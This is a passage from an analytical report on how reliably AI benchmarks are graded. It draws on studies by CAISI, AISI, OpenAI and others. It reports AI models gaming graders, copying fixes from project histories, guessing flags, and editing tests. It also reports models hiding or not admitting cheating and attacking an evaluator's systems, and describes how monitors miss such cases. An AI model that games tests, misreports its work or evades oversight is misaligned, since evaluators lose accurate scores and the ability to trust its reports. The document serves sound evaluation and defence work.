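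Dan and colleagues made some kinds of cheating much harder. Before they restricted network access, 32 of 642 runs by Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 had downloaded the repository that the task came from. They also began grading each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, which caught several runs in which an agent had forged a missing software component outside its patch. These measures support the paper's subtitle, which calls V2 "harder-to-game", but not its later reference to "a correctly graded split", because a fresh environment cannot stop a wrong patch from passing weak tests.

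Rajan's 23% also needs careful wording. Like his other attack rates, it isn't the share of leaderboard passes that are wrong. The attacker could read the tests in one of its two attempts at each task, and models made all the judgements about which patches were wrong. Rajan didn't run the same attack on the original benchmark, so we can't tell from his result whether the repairs lowered the rate.

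The maintainers of Terminal-Bench released version 2.1 after a review found problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0. Rajan reconstructed 142 passing runs from the version 2 leaderboard and judged 4 of them to be wrong. All 4 came from two tasks with faults that version 2.1 had not fixed, which shows that the repairs were incomplete. In one task, the model had to write a program that draws random samples from a given distribution. The program failed on skewed distributions, but the grader tested it only on a symmetrical one. Rajan had mostly chosen tasks whose tests covered few of the requirements, so 4 in 142 is not an estimate of the whole benchmark's error rate.

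### An 87.7% reduction

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models cheated without being told to. The tasks involved several steps, such as searching logs or training a small model, and offered shortcuts like skipping a check or copying an answer from a stray file. Thaman then restricted access to files and checked each step more strictly, and the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%.

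The cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. This is a reduction of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6), or 87.7% of the original rate. The abstract gives both figures, but the lay summary of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on the conference's website says only that cheating fell by about 88%, which would also describe a fall from 65% to 8%.

Relative figures can also make comparisons misleading. For Opus 5 without hints, the Terminal-Bench repairs reduced successful attacks by 83%, which looks slightly weaker than Thaman's result. In absolute terms, the rate fell by 57.8 percentage points to 12.1%. The two studies also measured different things, because Zeng and colleagues told their models to cheat and Thaman did not.

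The remaining 0.8% is uncertain. Thaman detected cheating with fixed rules, then checked by hand 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no cheating. If those 50 were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unflagged runs that contain cheating is 5.8%, several times the remaining rate. New exploits are especially likely to escape rules written for old ones. Thaman therefore describes the measured rates as lower bounds and says that the hardening reduces "currently observed" exploits.

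The cheating rate also depends on the tasks. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions, even with the same shortcuts available. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The 13 rates on the standard tasks average 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline presumably includes harder or longer tasks too. Anyone who quotes the reduction should say which mix of tasks it covers.

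Thaman adds that the hardening did not reduce task success, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. The difference is not statistically significant, but as with the biology trial, that alone does not rule out a real reduction. "We detected no loss of task success" would be more accurate.

### Planted exploits

Evaluators can make cheating easier to detect by building a shortcut into a task themselves. They then know where it is and can often have a program check whether the model used it. Rajan cites several benchmarks that do this, including Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which uses command-line tasks.

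*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted three families of shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, tested seven leading agents, and classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed the validity of the result lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. The paper acknowledges that real research tasks offer subtler opportunities to cheat and that its three families do not cover every way agents cheat.

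They nevertheless describe their result as a lower bound on how often agents will inflate their scores when they can. The bound holds at most for shortcuts like the planted ones. If planted shortcuts are easier to notice than natural ones, agents may cheat less often on ordinary tasks than on the benchmark. For the same reason, removing every planted exploit is little evidence that a grader's unplanted flaws have been fixed.

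Planted flaws are more useful for testing the attacker. Suppose developers plant 20 flaws in a copy of their grader and the attacker finds 12. It missed 40% of them, so if it finds nothing in the real grader, that is only weak evidence that the grader has no flaws. If it finds all 20, finding nothing in the real grader is stronger evidence, provided that the planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones.

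### What a claim of robustness has to state

A report can fairly call an exploit "patched" if someone has run it again and seen it fail, as long as the report names the exploit and doesn't apply the word to the whole grader. It can fairly call a grader "hardened" if a named attacker now succeeds less often and honest solutions still pass. "Robust" is hard to defend unless the report gives the rate at which attacks still succeed, because readers will otherwise assume that rate is close to zero.

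Whichever word the authors choose, the report has to state six things. The right-hand column fills them in for the Terminal-Bench repairs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Claude Opus 5, told to cheat, with no part in making the repairs |
| Access | Tested both without and with the grader's code |
| Attempts | Three per task in each condition |
| Tasks | 102, chosen because a weaker model could still pass them after separation and validated honest solutions existed |
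| Remaining rate | 12.1% of attempts without the code (69.9% before the repairs) and 63.1% with it (99.3% before) |
| Cost to honest solutions | 91.2% of honest attempts passed, compared with 93.1% before |

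## Publishing exploits that are still open

Developers often know about an exploit before they can fix it. If they stay silent, readers can't tell which scores to trust, but a full description may teach other models how to cheat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, faced this choice when it searched its own past evaluations for cheating. It published the results in December 2025, before it had fixed every flaw.

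### What CAISI found in its own logs

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by finding it online. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

Solution contamination happens during the test, unlike the better-known problem of benchmark tasks leaking into training data, so it can affect tasks that are newer than the model. Evaluators can prevent it by cutting off access to information about the solutions, but fixing grader gaming usually requires a better grader.

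CAISI found successful cheating on SWE-bench Verified and on two security benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. In Cybench, the model solves puzzles from past competitions by finding a secret string called a flag. In CVE-Bench, the model has to attack a server through a known vulnerability. CAISI uses a private version of CVE-Bench with some extra tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the models did | Cases detected | Share of all logs |
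|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found flags or walkthroughs online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | o3 twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without a real fix | o4-mini five times | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | 15 | Disrupted the server without using the intended vulnerability | At least five models | 4.80% |

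The percentages are shares of attempts, not of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of the 498 tasks, and the five cases are 0.2% of those 2,490 attempts. All five came from o4-mini, so the relevant figure for its score is 5 of 498, or 1.0%. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, the number of attempts per task varied between models, so readers can't calculate a model's rate from the number of tasks.

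The CVE-Bench figure also doesn't show how unevenly the cheating was spread across tasks. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. On a benchmark of 15 tasks, three with loopholes could account for up to 20 percentage points of a model's score.

CAISI also admits to a leak in its own set-up. Agents found a Cybench solution string that had accidentally been included in a configuration file they could open. CAISI mentions this in a single clause and does not say how many scores it affected, so readers cannot correct for it.

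### How CAISI searched the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran and their output. CAISI had far too many to read by hand. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI gave each transcript to three different AI models, with a list of the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model scored its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5.

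The first versions of the system were designed to flag too much. They might flag every internet search, for instance. People then read the flagged cases and refined the rules. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers became more reliable when they knew the intended solution. They had also struggled to work out from the transcript whether an attempt had passed, so CAISI started giving them the result.

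People checked every case of successful cheating in the published counts. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases that the AI reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer is certain that a model cheated and the other two see nothing wrong. If seeing nothing counts as zero, the average score is 3.3, so the case is left out of the results.

CAISI therefore presents the percentages as lower bounds. It asks readers to treat them as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about how any model behaves. It had also collected the logs for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied between benchmarks. The table can't support a ranking of the models by honesty, although a reader could easily use it that way.

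Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of flag guessing tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. Successful cheating was rare partly because existing defences worked, so its rate is a poor guide to how often models try to cheat or what would happen on a benchmark with weaker defences.

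After the review, CAISI removed internet access from its coding evaluations and limited it in its security evaluations to package installation and approved websites. It also rewrote unclear instructions. The CVE-Bench prompt now warns that disrupting the server without using the named vulnerability counts as a failure. At the time of publication, CAISI was still working to adopt an updated version of CVE-Bench that closes the technical loopholes. Until it does, the rule works only if the model obeys it or somebody checks.

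### What an undisclosed flaw does to a ranking

CAISI's detected cases would barely change most SWE-bench scores. The developer IQuestLab had a more serious problem with the same benchmark. It announced that its coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% and GPT-5.1 at 76.3%. The tasks are old bugs from real projects, so the later history of each project contains the fix. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had run the test with outdated software images that left this history visible. When IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment, its model scored 76.2%, just below both.

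Machine Herald (2026), citing a team at Berkeley, reports that the model copied answers from the project history in 24.4% of its attempts. If IQuestLab made one attempt at each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, that is 122 attempts. The corrected score is only 26 tasks lower, so most of those attempts probably either failed despite the copying or would have passed without it. Looking at later history also doesn't always help, since CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 read later changes on SWE-bench Verified without reaching the actual fix.

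The share of attempts with cheating is a bad estimate of how much a score is inflated. If all 122 attempts with cheating had passed and IQuestLab had counted them as failures, the score would have fallen to 57.0%, far below what the model achieved when it couldn't cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's score similarly depended on how METR counted the attempts with cheating. Fixing the exploit and running the test again avoids having to choose how to count them, although the new score also includes the usual variation between runs.

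IQuestLab had published its transcripts, and outside users worked out what had gone wrong, according to a January 2026 Hacker News discussion. One commenter thought it was an honest oversight, while another complained that the researchers could not have looked at their own output. If 24.4% of the transcripts contained copying, a random sample of ten would have included at least one of them 94% of the time, which supports the complaint.

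The benchmark's maintainers had already fixed the flaw, but that did not help a team still using the old images. A report should therefore state which version of a benchmark the evaluators used and which known flaws they fixed. For example, the method notes in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* state that Epoch AI removes all project history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access.

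Other corrections have been larger. A 2026 study of cheating on popular agent benchmarks lowers one leading entry's score from 81.8% to about 71.7%. That ten-point difference is more than three times the threshold below which Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps. Scores inflated by loopholes can also be unfair to other models because, as CAISI's *Background* points out, loopholes effectively penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

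### "We reviewed the transcripts and found no cheating"

How much a sentence like this should reassure readers depends on what the reviewers looked at and how much they would have missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on this in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers security tasks where models had to find a hidden flag within stated rules. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but every model it tested did so in some attempts. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

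AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many the monitor missed. Like CAISI, AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules. An evaluator who asks only "Did you cheat?" could therefore get an honest "no" from a model that broke the rules.

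Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough either, because models often did not mention the cheating there. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A reviewer who sees only the reasoning would miss the cases where the model did not mention the cheating, so anyone who claims to have reviewed transcripts should specify whether the reviewers could also see the commands.

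AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. Because this claim is limited to what AISI knows, it would be stronger if AISI also reported how many transcripts people read and what share of known cheating cases they caught.

Those two numbers are enough to calculate an upper bound on the share of attempts that contain cheating. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts, finds no cheating, and would notice 80% of cases. If a share *q* of all attempts contains cheating, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.8*q*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3.7%. The bound would be 3.0% for a reviewer who notices every case and 5.9% for one who notices half. The evaluator could write: "We read 100 randomly chosen transcripts, including every command,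 and found no cheating. In a test on known cases, we caught 80%. Up to about 4% of attempts could still contain cheating."

The calculation requires a random sample, and reviewers often don't draw one. In an earlier project, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 security tasks ten times each. People read only a selection, and the researchers acknowledge that a better procedure would have let them put a statistical bound on how common each problem was. The review still found a serious problem that, unlike cheating, can lower a score. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so no one could tell from its score whether it was able to solve those tasks.

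Some behaviour is first detected outside the transcripts. In one AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Evaluators who rely on transcripts alone may discover such behaviour too late.

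### An exploit discovered in training

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its developers also intended its grader to serve as a training reward. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) document how a model learned to exploit the grader.

The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence written by people. It requires exact matches for details like the email's identifier, but an AI judge assesses the wording of messages. In search tasks, the only such action is the final message to the user, so the grade depends almost entirely on the judge. During training, the model learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers.

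Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on the message's style. They report that it fixed this problem and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. They don't give cheating rates before or after the change, so the evidence supports "we saw no further exploits in our follow-up training" better than a general claim that the reward is now robust.

They also compared the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on 450 attempts. The grader agreed with people 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. An AI judge working alone agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. Even with a grader this accurate, a model in training can drift towards the rare kinds of answers that the grader gets wrong. By publishing the exploit along with the accuracy figures, Froger and colleagues warn other developers that high accuracy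 on a fixed set of attempts may not last once a model trains against the grader.

### How much detail to publish

The case for publishing is that users can discount inflated scores and other people can repair the flaw, and both have happened. SWE-bench hosts the transcripts of leaderboard entries, so users could go back and assess how much the project-history flaw had affected the results. CVE-Bench's developers described the loopholes models could use and released a version that closes them, which CAISI then set out to adopt. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not made the preferred setting clear.

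The case for withholding details is that models and competitors may learn the exploit. An agent with internet access can look up a published method during a test, as GPT-5 did with Cybench walkthroughs, and the method may also end up in a later model's training data. A company could deliberately copy it to raise its leaderboard rank. Experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest these concerns are reasonable. Their list of publicly known exploits helped Claude Opus 5 cheat the original Terminal-Bench graders, but not the repaired ones.

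That contrast suggests that the danger of publishing a method depends mainly on whether the flaw it exploits has been fixed. But secrecy offers limited protection, because models find many exploits without help. Several models independently discovered the same CVE-Bench loopholes, including GPT-4o, which was far from the strongest in CAISI's tests. Later models may also exploit a flaw that does no harm today. A member of the SWE-bench team said on Hacker News that the project-history flaw went unnoticed for so long partly because only more recent models seemed to exploit it.

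One compromise is to disclose that the flaw exists, which tasks it affects and how much it changes scores, but withhold the method of exploiting it. Users need the first three to interpret a result. The method is mainly useful to the people who maintain the grader, and the evaluator can send it to them privately. But outsiders then can't check the claim, and a maintainer who faces no public pressure may never fix the flaw. An evaluator who withholds a method should therefore set a date for publishing it.

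Evaluators have made different choices:

- **Publishing the method:** CAISI showed excerpts from transcripts in which models cheated, including the commands they used. The Berkeley team published exploits for eight benchmarks, and Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that they scored 100% on six of them without solving a task. Froger and colleagues printed an example of their exploit, but only after fixing the grader.
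- **Holding back part of the material:** CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, and that evaluators with secret tasks publish transcripts for a representative subset. This would let outsiders check the method while the remaining tasks stay secret.
- **Publishing the effect without the method:** AISI reports how often each model tried to cheat and by what general means, without giving instructions. It comes closest to the middle course, but it does not identify the affected tasks.

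Complete silence is harder to document, because a report that conceals a known flaw looks the same as one whose developers never found any.

### A disclosure entry for the 24 tasks

The fictional team with 24 tasks could use the middle course. After training, its model passed 16 tasks, and an attacker that couldn't see the grader's code found no exploit. Suppose a developer later reads the code and discovers that the graders for three of the passed tasks accept incomplete repairs. Nobody has reviewed the transcripts, so the team doesn't know whether the model used the flaw.

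If the model did the intended work on all three tasks, its score is 16 of 24, or 67%. If it exploited all three, and the team counts cheating as failure, its score is 13 of 24, or 54%. The report should give the range of 13 to 16 wherever it gives the score, including in the summary.

The table shows the team's entry next to one for CVE-Bench, compiled from CAISI's findings.

| Field | The fictional team | CAISI's version of CVE-Bench |
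|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | Tasks 5, 11 and 19, all passed | Several of 15, including at least three that more than one model exploited |
| Kind of flaw | Grader gaming: the tests accept incomplete repairs | Grader gaming: the grader accepts disruption by means other than the intended vulnerability |
| Evidence of use | Unknown, no transcripts reviewed | AI reviewers detected it in at least five models, and people confirmed the cases |
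| Effect on the score | 13 to 16 of 24 (54–67%) | At least 4.80% of all attempts, pooled across models |
| Status | Open, method sent privately to the grader's maintainer | New rule in the prompt, technical loopholes not yet closed |
| Reason it is unpatched | The first repair rejected a correct solution | CAISI was still adopting the benchmark's updated version |

CAISI's evidence that models used the flaw is much better than the fictional team's. But the team's entry is more useful for correcting a particular score, because CAISI's 4.80% combines all its models. The ideal entry would include confirmed cases and a corrected range for each model.

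The range of 54% to 67% covers only the uncertainty about cheating on the three tasks and assumes that the other 13 passes are genuine. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from having just 24 tasks. The Wilson interval is about 35% to 72% for 13 passes and 47% to 82% for 16, so the team's estimate of the pass rate on similar tasks runs from about 35% to 82%.

The flaw also affects the claim that training improved the model. A newly learned exploit would appear among the seven tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. If all three tasks are among those seven and the model cheated on each, only four of the gains are real, and the two losses remain. The net gain then shrinks from five tasks (21 points) to two (8 points), and the exact McNemar *p*-value rises from 0.18 to 0.69.

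The team should also list any failed tasks whose graders have the same flaw. The flaw does not change this model's score on those tasks, but another model might exploit it and appear better.

Reading three transcripts would take very little time, so "no transcripts reviewed" is a weak excuse if the team still has them. If they show two genuine repairs and one exploit, the score becomes 15 of 24 under the rule that cheating counts as failure. The team would then have to keep the entry in the report, because the next model could still exploit the flaw.

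## Scores on public tasks and claims of generalisation

Developers can correct a score for a known flaw, but the corrected score still describes only the tasks they ran. It is a poor guide to performance on new tasks if the model was trained on the old ones, a problem evaluators call contamination. Public benchmarks carry this risk because AI companies train models on text and code from the internet, which may include the tasks and their solutions. Contamination was one of the reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, the first of two coding benchmarks it stopped recommending that year.

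### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

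OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- **Tests that are too narrow (49 tasks):** These tests demand one particular implementation. In one task, they look for a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.
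- **Tests that are too wide (26 tasks):** These tests check for work that the description does not request. One task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the project's developers fixed at the same time.
- **Other problems (7 tasks).**

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, all of which were hard for o3. A faulty test can make a task hard, so the 362 unaudited tasks probably have fewer flaws of this kind. Applying 59.4% to the whole benchmark would give 297 flawed tasks, which is probably too high. The audit supports a minimum of 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4%.

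Even this minimum depends on what counts as a flaw. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, and noted that a looser standard would give a figure near the lower end.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The best score was already close to that, which supports OpenAI's view that the benchmark had little room left to measure progress. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might pass a few by luck. A score far above 83.6% would be hard to explain without some knowledge of the hidden tests.

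Models seemed to have such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's reasoning included both the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they recalled. GPT-5 had the reference solutions, so another judge checked whether it had leaked answers in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce a reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier.

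This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model recalled or how many points this added to its score. Its conclusion that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability therefore goes too far. A more defensible conclusion is: "At least 16% of the tasks have flaws that can cause correct work to be marked wrong, and three leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. We cannot tell how much of the recent six-point gain reflects better programming."

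### A finding reversed in citation

An OpenAI audit found tests that "reject functionally correct submissions". The May 2026 version of the BenchJack paper, by Wang and colleagues, cites the audit as finding "flawed tests that could pass with incorrect solutions", which appears to reverse the error.

If a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, OpenAI's finding implies that some of the 100 failures may be correct work, so the score may be too low. The citation implies instead that some of the 400 passes may be wrong, so the score may be too high. The citation also attributes the flaws to over half of "a sampled subset" but omits that OpenAI had chosen tasks its model found hard, so a reader could easily take "over half" as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

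The paper's main argument still holds, because Wang and colleagues built their own exploit for SWE-bench Verified and Rajan's audit also found tests there that accept wrong patches. The benchmark has errors in both directions, so nobody can tell from OpenAI's audit alone whether scores are too high or too low overall. An author who cites an audit should state the direction of the errors and how the auditors chose the tasks.

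### The 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had tested Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete reference solution. But OpenAI had not yet reported a comparable audit of Pro's tests. It published one in July 2026 and withdrew the recommendation.

By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the results as about 30%. This is a share of the whole public benchmark, unlike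 the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, but nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

Models can pass some of the tasks classed as broken. The best model's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but only 531 remain after removing the 200 broken ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, but the agents judged this to be the main problem in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. At least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', were therefore on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or already known them.

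The rise could have several causes. Newer models are probably better programmers. They may also have trained on the public tasks, or on later versions of the projects that contain the fixes. OpenAI points out that this exposure especially helps with vague tasks on SWE-bench Verified, because a model can remember a detail that the description omits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from project histories during the test, which had already led the ranking organisation Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro.

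Changes to the harness can also raise scores, for example by giving the model better tools or more time, or by removing faults. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports finding and fixing several problems in the software it used to run the benchmark. It checked its set-up by reproducing a score OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4.

Evaluators could separate these causes if they had a held-out set and could still run the old model. The following numbers are made up:

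| | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old harness | 23% | 22% |
| Old model, new harness | 35% | 34% |
| New model, new harness | 80% | 62% |

The new harness adds 12 points on both sets. Replacing the model then adds 45 points on the public tasks but only 28 on the held-out ones. Those 28 points carry over to unseen tasks, and the other 17 come from something specific to the public tasks, such as exposure or tuning. With at least 700 tasks in each set, sampling error in the new model's 18-point gap would be only about 5 points either way.

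This division is still approximate. If the new harness helps the new model more than the old model, the 12 points understate the harness's effect on the new model. The evaluators would have to run the new model in the old harness to find out. A held-out set also can't correct for broken tests if the same process produced both sets, because the same faults would raise or lower both scores.

SWE-bench Pro has unpublished tasks. A guide by Verdent, a software company, lists 858 held-out and 276 private tasks in addition to the 731 public ones, and says that results are published only for the public and private sets. OpenAI gives only public scores for the eight-month rise. Those scores are compatible with a large real improvement, but they cannot show how large it was.

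Evaluators can also hold out tasks by date. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen these vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra still led the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but its score fell to 39.0%, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder to attack, so exposure in training may not explain the whole drop.

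### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation takes secrecy further with its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on a grid. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same secret games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

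The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test a model that runs there. The company must agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize admits in its testing policy that some information may still leak over time, which is why it calls these games semi-private. It reserves the fully private games for a competition and shares them with very few people.

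ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap can indicate leakage. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize's April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private ones. The higher public score fits the paper's description, although exposure to the public games could also explain it.

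The scores measure how efficiently a model plays, not the share of games it completes. On each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the maximum score for a game is 100%.

A score near 62.7% can therefore arise in different ways. A model that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 62.7%. A model that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels but never finished the last would score 66.7%.

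The human benchmark also needs explaining. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations into a shorter form, a process called compaction. ARC Prize tested both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

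| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When the setting is the same, the gap between the harnesses' scores ranges from 36 to 80 points. ARC Prize also runs each configuration only once. On the standard harness, Astra scored 18 points higher with no reasoning than with a little, but with one run of each, the difference could be chance. Since 99.9% is the highest of six results, "between 96.7% and 99.9%, depending on the reasoning setting" would be a safer summary.

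### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize originally planned to use no special harness for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. In an early test, researchers designed harnesses after seeing three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it.

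OpenAI set out its objections in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about a month before Astra's launch. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

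OpenAI's argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know how well the model works in practice. The two settings are general features with no advice about the games, so ARC Prize's evidence against custom-built harnesses does not apply to them. But a common interface is useful for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should manage without special memory features. ARC Prize now reports both scores with the harness clearly labelled.

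### What the 99.9% supports

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This is true with the Provider Adapter, where the lowest of the six scores was 96.7%, but not on the standard harness, where a score of 62.7% leaves plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI could have made the claim accurate by naming the harness in the same sentence.

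OpenAI's comparison with other models is more misleading. Its table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but the other two scores come from the standard one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and TNW itself had published it without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so its lead over Sol is 55 points rather than 92, which is still a very large improvement.

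Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness and compares this with the official 30.16%. Outsiders don't have the semi-private games, so the company presumably used the public ones. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Some of the difference between the two scores may therefore come from the games rather than the harness.

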